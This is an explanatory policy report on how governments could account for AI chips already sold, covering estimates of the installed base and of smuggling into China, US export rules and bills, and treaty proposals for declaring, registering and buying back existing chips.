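# Grandfathering, declaration, amnesty and buyback programs for AI chips already sold

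## The chips already in use and the options for covering them

AI chips are processors designed to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are the best known. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium, and Huawei makes the Ascend series in China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some newer rules and proposals would track chips after they are sold by recording who holds them or checking where they are.

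When a rule on AI chips takes effect, the chips already sold and still usable are its installed base. A government can leave these chips alone, require owners to report them, forgive or reward owners who come forward, add a tracking function to the chips, or buy them. Governments have tried versions of these measures on other goods, from firearms to ivory. How well they would work for chips depends first on how many chips there are, who has them and how long they last.

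### Why a rule at the point of sale misses them

A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute whose datasets supply most of the public numbers on this subject. Operators usually group chips in servers, with eight H100s (Nvidia's main Hopper chip) in a typical machine. In the Blackwell generation, they mount 72 chips in a rack that sells for roughly $3 million. Servers wired together to work on one job form a cluster, and the biggest clusters fill whole data centers. Colossus 1, in Memphis, holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

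Most chips change hands before they are put to use. Nvidia often sells chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. These companies sell servers to cloud companies, which rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Knowing who owns a chip therefore doesn't establish who uses it or where it is, and the chip designer's sales records may not reliably show any of the three.

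An export or sales rule applies when a chip is sold or shipped. The seller applies for a license and names the buyer and the destination. A chip that shipped before the rule needed no application under it, so it stays out of the records unless somebody moves or resells it in a way the law covers. The exception is a law that applies to use instead of sale, as a US rule of November 2026 does for some data centers abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of US export controls, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has limited capacity. He compared trying to check every data center, with no baseline of where the chips are, to searching for a needle in a haystack.

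### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Because chips differ so much in computing power, Epoch AI's open database *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export rules use a related score, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit width of the numbers. H100-equivalents are based on specifications, so two chips with the same rating can perform differently in practice.

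Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

That figure is already old. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *AI chips* page puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100-equivalents. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, adding about 13 million. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much, the total at the end of the year will be above 50 million, and well over half of it will be less than a year old. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how much the size of the installed base depends on a rule's start date.

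Epoch AI calculated that five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the figures for Google and China, and longform.social relays those for the other four companies.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
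| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | under 5 million | 24% |

Nobody counted these chips, so their numbers have to be estimated. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models using remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. This method yields 4.3 million Hopper and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive gave figures of 4 million and 3 million. That is decent agreement for such an indirect method, but the estimate for Blackwell, the newest and most powerful of these chips, is about 15% below his figure. Epoch AI bases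 its estimates for Google's chips on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and its estimates for Huawei's chips on those of analysts.

Assigning chips to owners requires a second set of estimates. Epoch AI relies on Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The remainder goes into a category called "Other", which includes the less visible owners and absorbs errors in the other estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from this category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

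The chips' location is even harder to determine, since an American company may build in Malaysia or Norway. Customs records are one source of evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Lists of known data centers are another source, but they cover a minority of the world's stock, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff who used one treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Cloud providers could disclose where their chips are, but they treat the number and distribution as highly confidential, so a paper that TIME covered had to count cloud "regions" instead of chips.

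### Estimates of smuggling into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

It combines two calculations. The first starts with reported cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model lowers that total to account for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second calculation uses the Chinese gray market. It multiplies an estimated number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by an estimated yearly volume for each (roughly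 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors, giving about 700,000.

The weakest input is the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This guess draws partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the suspected diversion on the list. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Courts have yet to settle most of these allegations, and the model's range for the Megaspeed case includes zero diversion.

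Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s. Its overall estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's market calculation uses the CNAS method.

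Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Mismatched customs data can have innocent causes, but the gap makes the low end of Epoch AI's range hard to dismiss.

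### Three kinds of holder

Large lawful owners are easy to cover. The five big American companies are named in analysts' estimates, publish accounts, and have a lot to lose from making a false statement to a regulator. An authority could ask them what chips they hold and compare their answers with the chip designers' reported sales.

The available data mostly do not identify small and second-hand owners, such as minor cloud companies, universities, startups and anyone who bought a used server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down its "Other" category, and the sales data behind it start only in 2022 for Nvidia and exclude gaming cards, which some AI practitioners use. These gaps barely affect the world total, but they leave out the old and cheap hardware that small owners are most likely to have. Many of these owners have broken no law and may not know that a rule applies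 to them.

Holders of diverted chips have a reason to hide, and many are beyond the reach of the US government. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. Middlemen in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere are more exposed to enforcement, but they may no longer have the chips when investigators arrive. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers. Such a requirement would help with future sales but do little to trace chips already sold.

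### Five options and what each one needs

Grandfathering exempts goods that existed before a rule from some or all of its requirements. It is attractive because owners do not have to do anything, but regulators need a way to tell old chips from new ones. Nvidia sold H100s from late 2022 and was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, so the model alone does not show when a chip was sold. Proving the date requires matching the chip's serial number to an invoice or shipping record. Without that proof, a chip bought after the deadline can pass as exempt.

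In a declaration, an owner reports to an authority which chips it holds and where. The authority needs legal power over the owner and an independent figure to check the report against. In the Megaspeed case, a comparison of import records with a site inventory revealed a gap that would not have appeared if the company had only stated its own holdings.

An amnesty promises no penalty, or a smaller one, to owners who declare or surrender unlawful holdings by a deadline. A government can also reward lawful owners for declaring, for instance with faster licenses. An amnesty appeals only to owners who expect to be caught otherwise, so it needs a credible threat of enforcement. Owners must also trust that the authority will not use their declarations against them later. A dealer in Shenzhen who has broken no Chinese law has little reason to accept an American amnesty.

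A retrofit adds a required feature to goods already in use. For chips, the feature usually proposed is location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. A technical check works only if the hardware can support it and the owner either installs it or cannot run the chip without it. Large cloud companies could update all their chips, but the buyer of a smuggled server has good reason to refuse an update.

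In a buyback, a government purchases existing goods to remove, destroy or relocate them. The government needs funding, must offer more than the chip earns its owner, and must keep sellers from spending the proceeds on new chips. The cost would be large but within reason. At $18,000 each, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion, but resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so a realistic total would be closer to $18 billion to $24 billion. The program would also make the government a new customer for smugglers.

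### The coverage rate

The coverage rate is the share of the estimated pre-rule stock that a program records, retrofits or removes. It depends heavily on the unit of counting. In a hypothetical country, for example, 1,000 owners hold 1 million H100-equivalents, and the five largest owners hold the same share as the American giants do worldwide.

| Group | Owners | Holding of each | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
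| Giants | 5 | 142,000 | 710,000 |
| Mid-sized companies | 95 | 2,000 | 190,000 |
| Small owners | 900 | about 111 | 100,000 |

A declaration rule that binds only the largest owners covers 0.5% of owners but 71% of computing power, while a voluntary program that attracts 800 of the small owners covers 80% of owners but only about 9% of computing power. This favors starting with the largest holdings, as proposals for staged registration by cluster size would do. The share of owners covered is therefore a misleading measure of a program's success. The number of chips covered can mislead too, because 60 A100s, an older Nvidia model, are equivalent to only 19 H100s.

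The denominator matters just as much when the target is diverted chips. If an amnesty brought in 100,000 H100-equivalents, its coverage rate would be 34% at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 15% at the median and 6% at the high end, and no one could say which was right. A program that covered every lawful chip in the world would cover about 97% of the whole stock but none of the chips that smugglers had moved.

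### How long the old chips matter

Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, but notes that the exact figure is disputed. Chips stop being used to train frontier models before they are retired. For leading designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

A chip's value should fall faster than the hardware wears out, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years. If the price of an old chip tracked the cost of buying the same computing power new, a $25,000 H100 would be worth $12,500 after 2.5 years and about $6,000 after five.

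The market in 2026 has not followed that curve. Rental prices per chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. A government that had based its buyback offers on the textbook depreciation schedule would have offered far too little.

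Sales growth shrinks the old chips' share of the total much faster than wear does. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be a little under 40% of everything ever sold by the end of 2026 and about 15% by the end of 2027, even if none of them broke. Spending may not keep growing that fast, so the share could fall more slowly. On these numbers, an exemption for old chips would hide a large part of the world's computing power from a regulator for about two years, and rather little after that.

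That holds if the regulator cares about the exempt chips' share of total computing power. If the worry is that someone could secretly assemble a fixed amount of computing power, growth in the total does not reduce the risk, and the exemption matters for as long as the chips run. Smuggled chips in China will probably run longer than most because their owners cannot easily buy replacements.

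## How US export rules and bills treat chips already abroad

US export law applies when an item is exported from the United States, reexported from one foreign country to another, or transferred in-country, meaning that its end use or end user changes within one foreign country. An old chip that keeps doing the same work for the same user in the same data center meets none of these conditions, so it needs no exemption. The rules differ mainly in how much an owner can change before needing a license.

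### The AI Diffusion Rule

The broadest attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with quotas by country, and gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), a savings clause let some shipments that had lost their license-free status finish under the old rule if they were already under way.

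The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025), the chip makers' trade group, objected that the controls also applied to older, less advanced chips and servers "already deployed around the world". The controls did apply to this equipment, but the burden fell on resale and relocation. Under a worldwide license requirement, a Brazilian university that sold its used servers to another university in Brazil would be making an in-country transfer and might need a license. It would not have to do anything if it kept the servers and used them as before.

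BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026. The objection still matters because later rules and bills use the same three events.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) explained in a press release that the measure is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

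The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

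"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 95 eight-chip servers, worth just under $14 million at the price in the Supermicro case. The threshold is low compared with the size of the clusters that train frontier models.

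The count combines chips across "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. An operator with ten unlinked sites could apparently rent out 700 H100s at each, or 7,000 in all, without a license. Chips scattered like this would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could still run trained models for many users.

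The most important provision for old chips covers later changes of use. If a data center bought its chips for one purpose and later starts supplying Chinese-headquartered companies above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. For example, a data center in Malaysia that bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks would need a license to rent 1,000 of them to a Beijing company in 2027, because it would be supplying about 15.8 million TPP, even though no chip would have moved. It would not need one to rent out 700, which supply about 11.1 million TPP.

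The rule also restricts resale in five countries that BIS considers at higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a license. American-headquartered companies are exempt, but the exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These reports are a form of declaration, but they cover transactions, so they do not create an inventory of chips already in these countries.

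The rule's savings clause covers shipments already on their way when it took effect for 30 days, subject to conditions. Buyers had little warning of the exact terms, because BIS published the text only three days before the rule took effect. The Diffusion Rule had given companies four months, which is long enough to place extra orders and enlarge the stock of exempt chips.

### Why the 90-day deadline depends on the next purchase

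Some data centers were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. Section 744.24(b)(3) gives them until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license to continue. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions".

This is a strange penalty for breaking a licensing rule, probably because BIS has weak authority over a service that is already running. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a perceived gap in BIS's powers, which helped persuade the House of Representatives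 to pass the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

A Malaysian operator that bought its chips in 2024 and still rents them to the same Chinese customer is not shipping anything, and arguably has not changed how the chips are used. BIS can still threaten the operator because it controls whether the operator can buy American chips next year.

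For a growing cloud company, this is a serious threat. If global computing power kept growing at its recent rate, an operator that could not add chips in 2027 would lose about 60% of its share that year. The threat is much weaker against an operator that does not plan to expand, can buy on the gray market or can set up a new company to place the next order. BIS tries to prevent the use of new companies by requiring exporters and data centers to check who owns their customers.

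BIS also threatens import restrictions or new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. This threat could matter more than the 90-day deadline, because a host government can inspect data centers that BIS often can't.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

Lawyers disagree with parts of BIS's account of what was legal before November 2026. BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", under which exporting advanced chips for a Chinese-headquartered company already required a license. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley says that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to countries where shipping the chips themselves would have required a license.

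BIS's own opinions support Wiley's view. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says the position that cloud computing power is not an export is nearly twenty years old. But the opinions concern the service, so BIS could argue that a company that bought servers specifically to serve one Chinese customer had exported them for that customer.

Whether the earlier service was lawful affects how many operators will apply for a license, because an application has to explain who the Chinese customers are. This is only paperwork if the service was lawful, but otherwise it gives BIS evidence against the operator. In the preamble, BIS describes the 90-day provision as a way to continue the service, but doesn't promise not to punish past service. An explicit promise would make applying much safer.

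### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. Its sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the March text at length and compares its deadlines with the original's.

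| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic security mechanism | within 180 days of enactment | within one year |
| Commerce requires reports of failed checks and tampering | within 180 days | within one year |
| Commerce completes a study of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | mandatory | optional, up to two years after the study |

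These deadlines affect how many chips are sold abroad before the mechanism is required. If the bill becomes law in mid-December 2026 and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would buy about 50 million H100-equivalents between the old deadline in June 2027 and the new one in December. Since 2022, about 18% of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China. At that rate, around 9 million of those H100-equivalents would go abroad without a required mechanism, almost half as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. The number could be lower if growth slows or if Commerce acts before the deadlines, which Rehman points out it is free to do.

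The basic requirement applies to any covered chip "that is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". This is most naturally read as covering only exports and transfers made after the requirement takes effect. A server already in Singapore would then be exempt until its owner sold it to another company there or sent it to Indonesia. Chips that stayed in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would also be exempt.

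The bill does not clearly exclude chips already exported. The clause on stronger mechanisms applies "at the time" of the export, reexport or transfer, but the basic requirement has no such phrase. Commerce could try to argue that a chip exported in 2023 is also a chip "that is exported", which would mean the bill requires retrofitting American chips throughout the world. That reading seems strained, especially since the bill requires only what is practicable, but a cutoff date in the text would settle the question.

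On the natural reading, the November rule and the bill would treat an old chip as follows.

| What happens to the chip | November 2026 rule | Chip Security Act, March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the United States | No license | Exempt |
| Stays abroad, same use, no Chinese customers | No license | Exempt |
| Stays abroad, already serves Chinese companies above the threshold | License by February 17, 2027, or future restrictions | Exempt |
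| Stays abroad, starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold | License | Probably covered, as an in-country transfer |
| Changes hands between two Malaysian companies | License | Covered |
| Changes hands between two German companies, no Chinese owners or customers | No license | Covered |

The bill would go beyond current law by putting a condition on almost any foreign resale, such as the one between German companies, whether or not the resale needs a license.

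Meeting that condition does not require new hardware. The March text allows several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved destination, and Commerce would decide which to require. An auditor can count old chips as easily as new ones. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random or on short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. An owner could also borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones. Both problems are easier to prevent if the auditor already has a list of serial numbers.

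Section 6(c) of the bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. If Commerce recorded only future exports, the register would start nearly empty. Adding chips already abroad would require old sales records or declarations by the chips' owners.

Chip makers have resisted the bill. In March 2026 the SIA called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, an SIA member, could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Foster's account does not distinguish between new and old chips.

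The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time backed a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China. The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

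### What happens to a holder who comes forward

The rules treat diverted chips much more harshly than lawfully exported ones. General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. The prohibition applies to the chip through every later sale and has no expiry date. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the export was unlawful, so a buyer who ignores obvious signs can still violate it.

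The prohibition can also apply to chips made outside the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating the prohibition, because BIS thinks those chips were likely made in breach of US export rules.

A company that unknowingly bought smuggled second-hand servers therefore cannot lawfully keep using them, sell them or even store them once it finds out. It can ask BIS for permission to do what General Prohibition 10 would otherwise forbid, but BIS can refuse. A company that never investigates where its servers came from may find it easier to deny knowing that they were smuggled.

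A later change in licensing policy does not legalize chips that were already exported illegally. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to review them case by case if they met certain conditions (BIS 2026). A Chinese company might now get a license to import the same model that it already holds illegally, but the license would cover only the new shipment.

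The main way for a company to come forward is voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting its own violation to BIS before the government learns of it. BIS's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty for companies that do this. For 1,000 diverted H100s worth $18 million, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, or $36 million. If BIS considered the case egregious, disclosure would limit the starting penalty to $18 million, which officials would then adjust for other factors. BIS also holds it against a company if it deliberately chooses not to disclose a significant violation.

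Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the Justice Department handles them separately. Under a policy its National Security Division published in March 2024, a company that discloses a violation to the division, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can generally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine, though it must still give up its profits from the violation. Disclosing only to BIS does not qualify. The presumption against prosecution does not apply if there are aggravating factors, such as the involvement of senior managers or exports of especially sensitive items, and large-scale smuggling of AI chips could easily involve both.

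These policies do not amount to an amnesty because they have no closing date and leave the outcome largely to officials. They also suit exporters better than companies holding the chips. An American server maker that discovers it made an illegal sale has a business to protect and lawyers who deal with BIS regularly. A company in Shenzhen with a rack of smuggled chips would have to admit the violation to a foreign government, ask for permission to keep using the chips and probably lose the supplier who sold them.

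## Proposals to declare, consolidate and purchase existing chips

US export rules affect an old chip only when it moves, changes hands or gets a new use. Several proposals would also make owners account for chips that stay where they are. The most detailed is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk.

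Under a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require inspectors' approval above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

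They want governments to find old chips because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A declaration program that covered 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still miss 200,000, which could together reach the treaty's limit in about an hour and a half.

### What Article V requires

Article V of the draft covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network or have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are not covered, but adding a third brings all three under the treaty. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The November 2026 US rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies has a threshold about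 47 times as high.

Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find these clusters and move them into facilities it has declared to a new international technical body. By the same deadline, it would submit a register of the chips' locations, models, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and then update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer of chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

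Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could claim that any missing chip had failed, and someone could repair discarded chips and use them in secret.

Owners would keep their chips after consolidation under the draft treaty. Large data centers would stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters might have to move their hardware into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft also forbids owners to split up a cluster to get below the threshold. Otherwise, a company with 1,000 H100s could avoid the treaty's rules by spreading the chips over 63 sites.

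### Finding the chips and paying for them

Under Appendix D of the draft, every owner above the threshold would have to report its chips. Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers, interview data center staff, and inspect suspicious sites. International inspectors could check only a sample of the sales records.

Sales records often don't show where servers went after resale, and Scher and colleagues rate them as only somewhat useful in domestic searches for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer.

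Payments are meant to help with these smaller owners. A government could buy the chips and put them in a monitored facility, or owners could retain ownership but store the chips there, with subsidized electricity as an incentive. The government could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure they are destroyed. Scher and colleagues rate these programs as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but give them no role in domestic searches for clusters of 10,000 or more.

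The electricity subsidy looks too small to persuade many owners by itself. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a year of free electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $600, while the chip is worth around $18,000. Free cooling, space and maintenance would make the offer more attractive to a university with an overcrowded server room.

Payment alone would also do little for someone holding smuggled chips, who would need a promise of immunity as well. The compensation plan doesn't include one, and Appendix D relies on sting operations, informants and surveillance to deal with the black market. Immunity matters less in China, where trade in these chips is legal. The Chinese government could register or buy smuggled chips without pardoning anyone, although it might not want to reveal how they arrived.

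### Why the largest clusters come first

Appendix D registers clusters in stages, starting with those that could break the training limit fastest. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this capacity, which leaves about 10¹⁵. The time a cluster needs is therefore:

seconds = FLOP limit ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵)

For 1,000 H100s and the limit of 10²⁴, this gives about a million seconds, or 12 days.

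| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

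For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time the cluster could finish a banned training run. The deadlines fit less well for clusters whose sizes fall between those in the table. A cluster of 9,000 H100s, for example, would have until day 10, when it could already have reached the limit seven times over. All owners must report on day 1, which reduces this risk, but monitoring starts in stages.

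The first deadlines are realistic only if governments prepare in advance. Under Appendix D, governments should locate all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. The appendix's last deadline, two years, conflicts with Article V, which gives every covered cluster 120 days. The current draft leaves unclear which deadline would apply to a startup with 50 H100s.

Scher and colleagues expect this schedule to cover most chips quickly, even though covering most clusters would take much longer. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very large clusters and many small ones, and fit it to a dataset of AI supercomputers.

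The share of the world's computing power that day 1 covers depends on how much small clusters outnumber large ones. Suppose that clusters range from 16 H100-equivalents to 300,000, the size of Colossus 1. If clusters become about three times as numerous with each tenfold drop in size, those above 10,000 H100-equivalents hold 82% of the computing power. If they become ten times as numerous, those above 10,000 hold 35% and those below 1,000 hold 42%.

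The first case is probably closer to the truth, because the five big American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and build very large data centers. But a company can spread its chips over many sites, and lists of supercomputers are most likely to miss small clusters. The claim that most chips would be registered quickly is plausible, but the data behind it are weakest for the owners who are hardest to find.

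### Registries that start with new chips

Most registry proposals begin at the factory, where tracking is easiest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners as part of a system for checking that nobody secretly trains a large model. Monitors would count advanced chips at the fewer than two dozen factories that can make them, then follow the chips through packaging and shipping. The directory would link each chip's serial number to its final owner, who would have to report any resale or damage.

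Inspectors would then check a random sample of the listed chips. Shavit estimated how many inspections this would take in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

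This takes surprisingly few resources, but it works only for chips in the directory, because inspectors can't select a chip that nobody has listed. A chip sold before the directory existed would have to be added another way, such as through an inspection of the data center where it is installed, which Shavit suggests as a second check. Shavit also notes that the sooner the hardware measures begin, the more chips they can cover.

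Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting a registry with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would report transfers of advanced chips, and in a later phase the last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip went missing. Existing chips that are not transferred would go unreported.

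Asking the largest chip owners for a one-time full inventory would be an easy way to add many old chips to this registry. These owners are four of the six companies, and they held about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their inventories would cover more old chips than years of transfer reports. Belfield separately proposes that owners of large data centers notify the US government, which would reveal some old chips in aggregate but not identify each one.

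### Declarations modeled on arms control

Nuclear treaties require countries to declare what they already have. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how chip accounting could work in a similar way, but stresses that this is not a policy recommendation. Each country would declare the location, specifications and serial numbers of its advanced AI chips, and could keep data center chips only at approved types of sites.

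Inspectors would check the declarations by asking to see a random sample of the listed chips, searching for unlisted ones, and watching the destruction of chips that owners wanted to discard. During a search, they would guard the exits so that nobody could carry chips from one room to another ahead of them.

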